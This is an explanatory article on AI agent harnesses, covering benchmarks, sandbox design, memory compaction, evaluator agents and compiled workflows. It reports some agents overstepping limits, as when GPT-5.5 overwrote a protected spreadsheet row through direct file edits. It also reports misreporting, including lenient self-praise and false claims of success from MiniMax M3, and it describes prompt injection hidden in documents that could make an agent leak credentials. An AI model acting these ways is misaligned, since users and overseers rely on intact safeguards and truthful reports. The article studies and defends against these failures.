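Newer models are better at using simple tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only a command line and a text editor when it set its record on real software issues in late 2024, so a good result no longer required a long list of special commands.

The harness can still make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness that the test's organisers use for every provider, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI says that its harness changes two settings to match real-world use better and that it did not design the changes for this test, but the higher score still reflects both the model and the harness.

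*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that interfaces like the one in SWE-agent are temporary, and that developers should design programs from the start for machines to call. Until they do, agents will need to use a lot of software through the screen.

### Using a computer through the screen

The standard test of this ability is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on real desktop systems. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as an instruction, a saved state of a virtual computer, and a script that checks the computer afterwards to determine whether the agent succeeded. The agent receives screenshots and responds with mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and key presses. A run ends when the agent completes the task, hits a failure such as a program crash, or runs out of steps.

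Agents have little room left to improve on this test. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers the test's revised version, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%. Several developers have reported scores above the human level, according to *cua-speedrun*. But the tasks are short, typically taking a person about two minutes each.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a much harder test of 108 tasks, the median of which takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the rules in a PDF, finds receipts in an email account, compares them with bank records and fills in an old-fashioned web form. While it works, a new email changes what it has to claim. The instruction leaves out some details, but the agent can ask a simulated user questions.

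Tasks in the test have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent reaches, while full completion requires all of them. When the test appeared in June 2026, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, at a cost of about $72 per task.

Scores have risen quickly since then. On the version 2.1 tasks that work without internet access, Anthropic reports partial scores of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are not directly comparable with the June ones because the tasks and grading have changed between versions. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 72.6% on an earlier version.

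An agent can earn a high partial score and still leave many tasks unfinished. Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and full completion of 41.7%, on tasks and grading that Anthropic had modified. Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, reached 66.9% and 32.0%. Full completion usually matters more to someone who wants an expense claim paid, since a claim with one wrong account code may be sent back.

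Agents have also become faster. *cua-speedrun* cites a 2025 study in which agents took longer than people on the original OSWorld tasks. OpenAI simulated response times on OSWorld 2.0 and found that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. People took a median of 1.6 hours on the full set of tasks. OpenAI tested only a subset, so the comparison is rough, but agents no longer seem slower than people on long tasks.

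Many agents now mix screen control with code. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those and the screen. Code is faster, but it can bypass protections in the visible program. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 directly edited the file behind a spreadsheet and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but failed to record one of the required approvals.

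### Separating the agent from its sandbox

An agent that works for hours on a company's data needs a place to run, a record of its progress and access to accounts. In April 2026 Anthropic described how it had rebuilt its Managed Agents service to provide these. At first, Anthropic had put the harness, the sandbox and the record of the run into one container, a packaged computing environment with its own files and programs. When the container failed, the run was lost. When a run got stuck, engineers could not tell from outside whether the harness, the network or the container was at fault, and they could not simply look inside, because the container often held customers' data.

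Anthropic then separated the parts. The harness now runs outside the sandbox. It uses the sandbox through a single function:

execute(name, input) → string

The harness sends the sandbox the name of a tool and its input, and receives text in return. It needs no other information about the sandbox, which could be a container, a phone or a customer's own server. A third component, the session log, stores every event in the run outside both the harness and the sandbox. The log can hold more than the context window, so the harness can retrieve earlier events even after removing them from the prompt.

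This separation makes crashes less damaging. If a sandbox fails, the harness reports the failure to the model as an ordinary tool error. The model can retry, in which case the harness starts a new sandbox from a standard recipe. If the harness itself fails, a new one starts, reads the session log and continues from the last recorded event.

After a crash, the log may not show whether an action was completed. If the harness fails after the shop's payment service has sent the customer's $30 refund but before the log records it, the new harness cannot determine from the log whether she has received the money. A model that repeats the call would refund her twice. The payment service therefore needs its own protection, such as refusing a second refund for the same shipment.

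The new design also protects credentials, such as the passwords and access tokens for a company's accounts. In the old design, code that the model wrote ran in the same container as these credentials. An attacker could hide an instruction in a document, and if the model followed it, the agent could read the credentials and reveal them. In the new design, the tokens for outside tools stay in a separate store. When the model calls such a tool, an intermediary program fetches the right token, makes the call and returns only the result. The agent never receives the token, so it cannot reveal it, though it can still misuse a tool it has permission to call.

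Users also wait less for a response to begin. Previously, every session started a container before the model could respond, even if the agent never needed one. Now the model starts immediately, and the harness creates a sandbox only when a tool call requires it. Anthropic reports that the median time to the first word fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile time by more than 90%. These reductions apply only to the initial wait, so a long task will not finish 60% sooner.

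### How the loop fails

A script typically fails when its fixed steps do not fit the situation. An agent can choose different steps, but it can also keep choosing the same useless one. In 2022, Yao and colleagues found that their model often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions without finding a way out. They suspected this happened because they always took the model's most probable output, which tends to repeat a pattern already in the context.

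In the SWE-agent experiments, the repeated action was usually an edit. The agent would introduce a syntax error, try to repair it and produce another error in the same lines. These series of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved tasks on the smaller set, even though the harness discarded invalid edits. A harness can also detect repetition by comparing each call with the previous ones, then return a warning or end the run. It has to allow for legitimate repeats, such as checking every minute whether a file has finished downloading.

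A malformed tool call is easier to handle, because the harness can recognise it at once. The model may leave out a required input, name a tool that does not exist or write text that the software cannot parse. SWE-agent responded with an error message and asked again until it received a valid call. It then deleted all the error messages except the first to avoid cluttering the context. Format restrictions, which scripts also use, now prevent many of these errors, but a correctly formatted call can still contain wrong values.

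Agents can also act on a wrong or outdated picture of the environment. Sometimes the model identifies the right button but clicks slightly beside it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes such errors in AppAgent, an early smartphone agent. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals and still found click mistakes among current models, along with actions unrelated to the goal at hand.

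In other cases, the observation was correct when the agent made it, but the environment has since changed. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an advertisement moves around a hotel booking page. The model finds the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the model clicks. A person would follow the movement and close the advertisement easily. The agent sees only separate screenshots, so better reasoning about any one of them will not solve the problem. Faster responses would help, as would a tool that closes the advertisement by name instead of by position.

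Information can also become outdated more slowly. In the purchasing task, a new chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is handling another request, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often kept following the old rules. In a fixed loop, a message that arrives in another program reaches the model only if the model checks for it or the harness adds it to the context. The shop's harness should therefore add any new customer message to the log before the agent pays a refund.

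A model can stop too early or too late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Anthropic changed its harness to clear the context during long tasks. The next model it tried, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer behaved this way, so clearing the context only added overhead.

More often, an agent stops because it has performed the last visible step, without checking whether the result is right. In the expense task, agents submitted claims with wrong fields or missing documents. In a student visa application task, weaker agents submitted incomplete forms instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. *OSWorld 2.0* found that the models it examined spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. Those models date from the first half of 2026, and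 newer ones score much higher on the test. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome.

An agent can also continue long after it has any chance of success. In the SWE-agent experiments, successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and cost about twice as much. Yang and colleagues concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to help much. This comparison is not conclusive, since harder tasks take longer and fail more often. *OSWorld 2.0* tested the question more directly by giving GPT-5.5 limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, and the model completed about 14% of tasks at each limit.

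The right limit depends on the model and the task, so developers have to find it from their own runs. If successful refund cases almost always finish within eight calls, a limit of fifteen leaves room for an unusual order and sends a stuck case to staff before it becomes expensive. A step limit is less useful on tasks that take hours, because a successful run may also need hundreds of steps, and the agent may stray from its goal long before it reaches the limit.

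## Keeping a long run on track: memory, planning and checking

The agent in the last section refunded a broken vase in five model calls. If the shop asked it to clear a backlog of 400 damage claims overnight, it would need about 2,000 calls. It could fail at that job even if it handled most individual claims well.

One reason is the growing log, which usually causes problems before it fills the context window. As the log gets longer, the model finds it harder to pick out the information that matters, which developers call context rot. After hundreds of pages of order records, the model may stop following an instruction from the start of the run, such as a rule to ask for photos of expensive items. According to *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking summaries of agents' work, agent systems now routinely shorten the log well before the window is full.

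The model may also stop too soon, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did near the limit of its context window. In the *AutoLab* (2026) experiments, models submitted optimisation work prematurely when they ran in a harness designed for small code edits, so the researchers added a prompt telling them to persist. Asking the model whether it has finished helps little, because models judge their own work leniently. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised results that a person would consider obviously mediocre, especially in design, where no test can measure quality.

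### Carrying information past the context window

The most common remedy is compaction. When the log reaches a certain size, a model summarises it, and the same agent continues from the summary. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in NOOA, an open-source harness from the chip maker NVIDIA. At 80% of the available context, NOOA summarises the history but keeps the initial instructions and the ten most recent events word for word. Other details are lost unless the summary includes them, and the summarising model has to predict what later steps will need. Compaction also loses some of the benefit of caching, because the provider has to reprocess everything after the edit.

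In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's success rate falls when a summary replaces its log. They interrupted the agent partway through 200 tasks that it had previously solved three times out of three. One of twelve models then summarised the log to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from the summary. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. The test was harsher than ordinary use, since the summary replaced even the most recent events. The agent also got only as many further steps as its earlier successful run had needed, so repeating even a little work could leave it with too few steps to finish.

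When a summary left out something important, the agent was more likely to repeat work it had already done. Other summaries stated a guess as fact, which was more common in runs that ended early with a wrong result. In the shop's backlog, a note that a customer had promised a photo might become a note that she had sent one, and the agent would then pay without seeing the photo.

Summaries can also fail outright. During one training campaign described in *T1* (2026), 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed because the requested length did not match the context budget, so the harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

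A context reset removes more, because the harness clears the context entirely and starts a new agent, which reads a written handover from the previous one. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes such a harness, and two Anthropic employees explained its procedure in a talk, AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026). An initial agent turned the user's request into a list of features, each with a test and marked as not yet passing. It also wrote a progress file and a script to start the program. Every later session began with an empty context. The agent read the progress file, checked that the program still ran, and chose one feature that did not yet pass. It built the feature, tried it in a browser, and marked it as passing only if it worked.

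The new agent starts without the clutter, but it also lacks anything the handover left out. Each reset takes time and tokens, because the new session has to work out where things stand. Mistakes in the handover also carry over to later sessions. For example, the initial agent could list hundreds of features, and later sessions then had to implement any bad design decisions in that list.

An agent can also keep notes and task lists in files without clearing its context. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest why this helps. When they interrupted programming tasks three quarters of the way through, the agent still completed 86.1% of them, because much of its progress was in the program's files. An agent that received the partly changed files but no summary still completed 71.9%. On web research tasks, where the evidence existed only in the log, the agent completed 34.6%.

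Files record results better than reasons. Program code, for example, does not show which repairs an earlier session tried and rejected, so the Anthropic team also had its agents keep a timestamped log of attempts, bugs and fixes. Agents can also damage their own notes, so the team stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format that its models were less likely to overwrite than a formatted text document. For the backlog, the shop could keep a table of all 400 claims and their statuses, and have ordinary code mark a claim as paid when the payment goes through.

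The fourth remedy is to store the full log outside the context window and let the model query it, as Anthropic's Managed Agents service does. The model can, for example, reread the events just before a particular action. No information is permanently lost, but the model has to notice that something is missing before it can look for it.

Devoto and colleagues tested a version of this in which the model also decides when to compact and which events to summarise, while NOOA archives the originals. They used 90 questions about US government finances that require reading many documents. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% correctly, compared with 21% when the harness made those decisions. The advantage shrank as the token limit rose. After 19% of its compactions, GPT-6.1 Sol went back to the archive for material it had removed.

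Other models benefited less. Claude Opus 5.5 edited its context in only 4% of tasks. When the harness warned it that a 64,000-token context was nearly full, it usually gave its answer instead of making room and continuing. Sonnet 4.5 also finished early, although Opus 5.5 did so after an explicit warning. Models can also compact too early. Unless told to wait until the context was 85% full, Opus 5.5 typically began compacting when a 128,000-token context was 16% full, and China's Kimi K3 when it was 29% full. With contexts of that size or larger, Kimi K3 scored about 8 points lower when it compacted early than when the harness handled compaction, while Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss.

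### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

An agent that remembers everything can still plan badly and accept poor work. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which separate agents handled planning and judging.

In the first experiments, which were on web design, one agent, the generator, built a page. Another, the evaluator, opened the page in a browser, graded its design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique for the next attempt. This went on for 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. Scores generally improved, though Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first drafts, written before any critique, were better than those the model produced without the grading criteria, so some of the improvement came from the criteria themselves.

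A separate evaluator is also a language model, and it tends to judge text and code from other language models leniently. According to Anthropic, developers can still get critical reviews from it much more easily than from a generator reviewing its own work. This took several rounds of reading logs and rewriting prompts. Early evaluators would find a real bug, dismiss it as minor and approve the work. The team also withheld the generator's reasoning from the evaluator, because it could have led the evaluator to overrate the work too.

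To build whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planner that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product description. The planner left out technical details because a mistake in them would have spread through everything built afterwards. The generator then built one feature per sprint.

Before a sprint began, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract" that defined "done". The generator then wrote the code, and the evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. The evaluator graded the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

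The contracts were specific. In a project to build a program for making video games, the sprint for the level editor had 27 criteria. One required that dragging the mouse fill a rectangle with the selected tile. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended, and that the function for filling the area existed but did not run properly when the user released the mouse. A vaguer criterion, such as "the editor works well", would have given the generator much less information about what to fix.

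Rajasekaran also gave the game maker request to a single agent running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. It finished in 20 minutes and cost $9. The program looked plausible, but in test mode the characters did not respond to the keyboard. The full harness took six hours and cost $200. It planned 16 features across ten sprints and produced a playable game. The game still had faults, including a character that overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it and a wall too large to jump over.

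A later run used Claude Opus 4.6 and a simpler harness to build a digital audio workstation, a program for composing and mixing music. The run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70. Three rounds of building accounted for about $114, three rounds of evaluation for about $10, and the plan for 46 cents. In the first round, the evaluator reported that users could not move clips along the timeline. In the second, it found that the record button did not work. The evaluator could not judge the music because Claude cannot hear, and the people who listened thought the music was poor.

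These results come from a few runs, and the person who designed the harness judged them. In the game maker comparison, the full harness had a more ambitious plan, an outside critic and a much larger budget, so the comparison doesn't show what a single agent would have built with $200.

### Parts that go stale

Rajasekaran then tested which of the assumptions built into the harness about the model still held. Rajasekaran first cut the harness back drastically, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. In the next attempts, Rajasekaran removed one part at a time.

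| Part of the harness | Weakness it addressed | What Rajasekaran did |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 finished early near its context limit | Dropped them with Opus 4.5, which no longer needed them |
| Sprints | The model lost coherence on long builds | Dropped them with Opus 4.6, which built for over two hours without them |
| Evaluation after every sprint | The generator left bugs throughout the program | Moved evaluation to the end of the build with Opus 4.6 |
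| Planner | The generator started without a plan and attempted too little | Kept it |

According to the 2026 talk, the first change came one model later, with Opus 4.6, so it is uncertain exactly when resets stopped helping. Either way, compaction could by then keep one session going through the whole build.

With Opus 4.6, the evaluator still found real gaps in the harder parts of a build, but it became unnecessary overhead on tasks that the generator could already do reliably. A developer who adopts a new model therefore has to test again whether the evaluator helps on the tasks at hand.

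### How much the harness adds in late 2026

Newer studies control for factors that the game maker comparison did not. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared harnesses in machine learning contests, giving each the same model, hardware and 24 hours. The simplest harness ran one continuous agent session with a few tools and sent the model a short message to continue whenever it stopped. With GLM 5.2, a strong open model, it reached medal level in 62.5% of contests, compared with 47.1% for the best of four elaborate harnesses. The largest gain in the experiments came from giving the model a shell and files instead of a chat interface, and nothing added to the single session produced a significant further gain.

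The elaborate designs kept some advantages. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one of them did better on average, although the difference could be chance. The single session also used more tokens. With GLM 5.2, its model use cost about $12 per run, mostly because its log kept growing, while AiScientist, a harness that starts fresh contexts for parts of the work, cost about $2. Resets can therefore save money even when the model no longer needs them to stay on track.

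The choice among ordinary harnesses now makes little difference to how often a strong model succeeds at software repairs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool and no context management, and 38 in OpenCode. Costs differed more, and with GLM-5.3-Flash the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

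Qwen3.8-27B was an exception on a larger set of tasks. It did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two, probably because OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, also found almost no average difference for Claude Opus 4.8 between Anthropic's harness and a neutral one, but Anthropic's harness was 9 points worse on repository tasks and almost 24 points better on contest problems.

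An overnight run tests an agent's memory more than fixing a single bug does. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) comes closer to such a run, with 36 long AI research and development tasks. The choice among three harnesses made little difference to the overall results of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code, and mainly affected how much results varied between runs. All three were general-purpose coding harnesses, so the study does not show whether a planner and an evaluator would have helped.

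Weaker models still depend on the software around them. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. The pattern was less regular in other model families, perhaps because the weakest models cannot use a complex harness. Simple protections can help very small models a great deal. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a harness that interrupts repeated failing calls and resets the context. Without that rule, a model with 0.75 billion parameters produced nothing on eight of 18 tasks where it had previously delivered a file.

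Some specialised harnesses still bring clear gains. In *Harness^2* (2026), an automatically improved harness raised the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash on a set of office, web and coding tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing its stored skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of work, lowered the score more than removing its prompts or scripts. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also reports better results for a fixed model on long computer tasks, but the average token use of Qwen 3.7-Plus rose from 10.7 million to 34.3 million per task, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

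Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) measured planning and checking separately in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, using customer-service tasks much like the shop's. They gave agents either a handwritten plan for the task or the same number of words in random order. The plans raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points (90% interval 1 to 13), mostly through gains on the more complex tasks. The models were mostly small or inexpensive, and plans that a model writes for itself may help less.

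In that study, the same model that had done the work also checked it, by reading the last eight messages of the conversation. It rejected 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the correct ones, at a cost of less than a cent per run. The share of runs that ended with the system accepting a wrong result fell from 57% to 21%. This check is useful to a shop that wants staff to review doubtful cases, but it came after the agent had acted, so rejecting a result did not reverse a refund the agent had already paid.

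Even a checker written in code can miss failures. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where agents build harnesses for other agents, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a checker that had to approve each task before the run could end. The checker still accepted three false reports of success from another model, MiniMax M3. Whether a check is worth having depends on how often it catches errors and how often it rejects good work, which the section on reliability covers.

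Developers can make a rough guess at which parts of a harness will last. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, tend to become unnecessary. The need for parts that limit each agent's context or separate roles depends less obviously on the model's strength. A task longer than the context window will always need some harness. Recent software fits this pattern. Of the three open-source harnesses compared in *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026), DeepAgents has been removing parts, while Pi has been adding session records and crash recovery. Even a better model needs these additions, because a crash can still lose a night's work.

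## Mixed designs: agents inside scripts and scripts written by models

Rajasekaran's harness for building applications mixed the two designs. It ran the planner, generator and evaluator in a fixed sequence, and each worked as an agent during its turn. Developers can also have a model write the script, or put one agent in charge of several others. In each mixture, code makes some decisions and a model makes the others, and this division largely determines where the system fails.

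### Agents as steps in a script

The shop could hand the step where its refund script went wrong, choosing the right shipment, to an agent and keep the payment in code:

```
handle(message, customer):
    order = find_order(message, customer)         # as in the old script
    if order is None:
        return pass_to_staff(message)

    f = agent(FIND_DAMAGED_ITEM, message, order,
              tools=[list_items], max_steps=10)   # returns shipment_id
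    if f.shipment_id not in order.shipments:
        return pass_to_staff(message)

    s = order.shipments[f.shipment_id]
    if s.price <= 100 and order.days_old <= 30:
        refund(s)
    else:
        pass_to_staff(message)
```

For order 5133, the agent returns the number of the vase's shipment, and the code looks up the price and refunds $30. Because the agent has no refund tool, a customer cannot persuade it to pay $500. It could still return the lamp's shipment number by mistake, and the code would then refund $60 because that shipment is also part of the order. The rest of the script is still rigid, so if the customer would rather have a new vase than a refund, the agent cannot arrange it because no later step sends replacements.

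*LLM-as-Code* makes the general case for this design. Its example is a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each one and writes a report. A model that runs the loop itself may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. Three lines of ordinary code visit every page exactly once, and the model only has to write the text. The paper applies the same reasoning to procedural rules. One of its production agents had a long list of instructions for adding features to a program, such as running the tests before uploading a change. Models follow such lists less reliably as the lists grow, and they tend to miss the procedural rules first. A script can run the tests without relying on the model to follow the instruction.

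The design also limits the amount of text in each model call. When a step finishes, the program keeps a short summary of it and leaves the working notes out of later prompts. The parent call still keeps one summary for every finished call, but summaries are much shorter than a full log. The paper therefore slightly overstates the benefit when it says that prompt length depends on how deeply the calls are nested and no longer on the number of steps. In a code review, for example, the program starts one agent for each changed file, then collects the findings, removes duplicates and sorts them by severity. If an agent stalls, the program can retry it, switch to a stronger model or record the file as unreviewed.

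The summaries can leave out details needed to spot a conflict between files. Suppose one file now stores prices in cents while another still reads them as dollars. Each file can look correct on its own, and the summaries may not mention the unit. A single agent that reads both files is more likely to notice the mismatch. The developer could add a step that compares files, but would have to think of the problem first.

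The paper's test results are promising but hard to interpret. An agent built this way on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of the OSWorld tasks in three categories (the browser, the operating system and jobs across several programs) with a limit of 15 steps. The public leaderboard listed the same model at 72.1% with a limit of 100 steps. The researchers took the comparison scores from the leaderboard rather than rerunning the other agents, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap. They accept that a loop run by the model may be better for open-ended work with no known stages, such as exploratory research.

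### Scripts that a model writes once

A model can also do most of its work before the first customer writes in, by turning a description of the task into a program. Other software checks the program, which then runs as ordinary code and handles every case. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare this to a compiler, which translates a program once so that a computer can run it many times.

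In one system, a person describes the workflow in a structured file. The model writes short functions of 20 to 50 lines, and the system inserts them into templates that developers have already tested. The resulting code must pass a security scan, syntax and type checks, a trial run in a sandbox and a comparison with known correct outputs. If it fails, the model receives the errors and tries again. The model sets the order of steps before it reads any customer's text, so instructions hidden in that text cannot change the order. Some defences against prompt injection rely on this property.

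Some steps still need a model when the program runs. In one of the paper's examples, a program decides whether an insurer should cover a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's chart and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood sugar value, the body mass index (BMI) and whether earlier treatments failed. Code then approves the drug for patients with diabetes, and for patients with a BMI of at least 30 whose earlier treatments failed. It denies all other requests. An auditor can trace each decision to a line of code, but if the model overlooks a diagnosis in the chart, the code will deny the request.

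The example also shows why someone should read the generated program. The specification requires a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100, but the main program printed in the paper checks the blood sugar value instead. The BMI check may be inside the function that reads the chart, but an auditor would have to read that function to find out.

The cost argument is simple arithmetic. Let *G* be the number of tokens the model needs to write the program, *r* the tokens per case when a model handles every case directly, and *c* the tokens per case when the program does. The program becomes cheaper after

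n* = G / (r − c) cases.

Trooskens and colleagues measured this on 400 tasks from a standard test of tool calling. With *G* = 9,600, *r* = 552 and *c* = 0, generating the program takes as many tokens as calling a model for about 17 cases. Over 1,000 cases, the program uses 57 times fewer tokens. The system produced a correct program for 384 of the 400 tasks, and the checks caught the other 16 before deployment. But a program that never calls a model cannot interpret a newly worded request, so these savings apply to structured inputs that keep arriving in the same form.

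Invoices were harder. On 5,680 scanned invoices from hundreds of vendors, a program that used only text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. When the program called a model for each extraction, it reached 80.0%, the same as a model that handled the whole invoice directly. On line items, the program with model calls scored 80.4%, against 74.5% for the direct method. Its median time per invoice was 2.7 seconds, compared with 6.3 for the direct method, but retries on about a tenth of the invoices raised its average to 10.3 seconds.

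*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) applies the idea to websites. Software first strips a web page down to its meaningful parts, which can shorten it by 85%. A model then uses a single call to write a list of browser actions, such as filling in a particular field or clicking the button that leads to the next page. A person reviews the list, and a small program carries it out as often as needed.

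| Task | Usable scripts | Correct runs among those |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting business listings | 46 of 50 | 98% |
| Filling in forms | 8 of 10 | 95% |
| Identifying a website's software | 47 of 50 | 96% |

Without human help, the method therefore succeeds about 90% of the time on the listings and 76% on the forms, though ten attempts are too few for a precise figure. Chundru expects small manual corrections to bring reliability close to 100%, but does not measure this. Writing a script cost between $0.002 and $0.092. Chundru estimates, from calculations rather than real runs, that an agent repeating a five-step job 500 times would cost $150, or $15 with heavy caching. Chundru and several of the *Compiled AI* researchers work for companies that develop this kind of automation.

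A coding agent can also write a script for a single job. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which Vonk describes, the steps of the script are themselves agents. Such a script is useful even if it runs only once, because a loop can make sure that each of 200 files gets its own agent, whereas a model choosing turn by turn might lose count. But a mistake in the script, such as a vague instruction, affects all 200 agents.

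### When the environment changes

A website may change after a script is written for it. An agent would look at the new page and adapt, but the script keeps looking for the old button. In Chundru's design, the program stops when it cannot find an element, when a pop-up or a slow page interrupts it, or when the extracted data do not have the expected form. It then sends the changed page to the model and asks only for a new way to find the missing element. The model does not change the order of the steps or take over the run. A person can also make the correction by hand.

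Chundru argues that such repairs will be rare, because major redesigns happen only once or twice a year and minor ones seldom affect the labels that the script relies on. Chundru gives no data on this and reports no test of the automatic repair. The method does not work on pages that draw their content as an image, where an agent that reads screenshots has an advantage.

A change that leaves the script running is more dangerous. Suppose a supplier's website adds a discounted price above the regular one, and the script continues to read the first price in the box. The result is a plausible number in the right format, so nothing triggers a repair. The refund script failed in the same way, except that here the environment changed after someone tested the code. A shop could have a model reread a sample of the pages each day and compare its readings with the script's, at a small fraction of the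 cost of running an agent every time. Trooskens and colleagues also recommend monitoring, since a provider's update to the model inside a step can change the results too. They did not measure how their programs held up over a long deployment.

### Searching for workflows automatically

A team with many solved examples can use software to search for a good workflow. The usual examples of this approach are ADAS and AFlow, both from 2024. In ADAS, a model writes new designs as code and tests them. AFlow organises its candidate workflows as a tree. It repeatedly picks a promising one, has a model modify it and runs the new version on sample problems.

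The search does not always improve on plain prompting. In the *CB-Orchestrator* experiments with GPT-4o-mini on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, plain prompting averaged 73.2%, AFlow 78.8% and ADAS 70.4%. *CB-Orchestrator* reached 81.4%. It builds a pool of workflows and trains a small selector to choose one for each question, so that easy questions can get a short workflow and hard ones a longer workflow with more checks.

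AFlow's workflows consist only of model calls, which limits them on work that depends on real data. *FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowScout, a system that searches for workflows that also call tools. It starts from records of solved tasks and extracts the most common pattern of tool calls. It adds model calls for planning and for writing the answer, then tests up to 30 variants on past questions. A model reads the errors from each test and proposes the next change, such as a new branch or a clearer prompt.

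The researchers compared the finished workflows with a ReAct agent on questions about finance, sports, travel and weather. Both used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers scored tool use by comparing the tool calls with a reference record, and a model graded the final answers. FlowScout scored 0.75 for tool use and 0.74 for answers, while the agent scored 0.39 and 0.63. FlowScout's answers also varied less between runs. But its workflows took 22.8 seconds per question, twice as long as the agent, and the search for the finance workflow alone took more than 15 hours.

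The score for tool use favours FlowScout because its search rewarded workflows that matched the same kind of reference record that the score uses. An agent that found another valid sequence of calls lost points. Comparing the answers is fairer, and shows a smaller gap. The tasks were also short, with at most six tool calls.

To test how FlowScout's workflows handle a change of tools after the search, Hao and colleagues replaced all the finance tools with similar ones that the search had never used. The workflows' answer score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, while the agent's score barely changed and remained lower, at about 0.61. The workflows adapt this well because they fix only the points at which a tool call happens, and a model chooses the specific tool at run time. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer model, FlowScout's advantage in tool use almost disappeared (0.55 for both), although it still gave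 better answers.

### A lead agent that directs others

In the third kind of mixture, a model directs the work throughout, as in the planner-executor design described earlier. A lead agent writes instructions for several workers. Each worker runs its own loop with its own context window and sends back a report. The shop could give its backlog of 400 damage claims to a lead with ten workers, so that each worker's context window would need to hold only 40 claims.

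Workers know only what is in their instructions, and the lead knows only what is in the workers' reports. If a customer files four claims that look suspicious only together, and each goes to a different worker, each worker sees one reasonable request. The pattern goes unnoticed unless the reports include the customer's name and the lead compares them.

#### When several agents beat one

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team to find out when a team is worth using. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs. In the second, a lead agent directed the workers. In the third, the agents debated as equals. In the fourth, a lead directed workers who could also talk to each other. The tests covered six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All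 designs had the same tools and the same total number of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

| Tasks | Single agent | Team with a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
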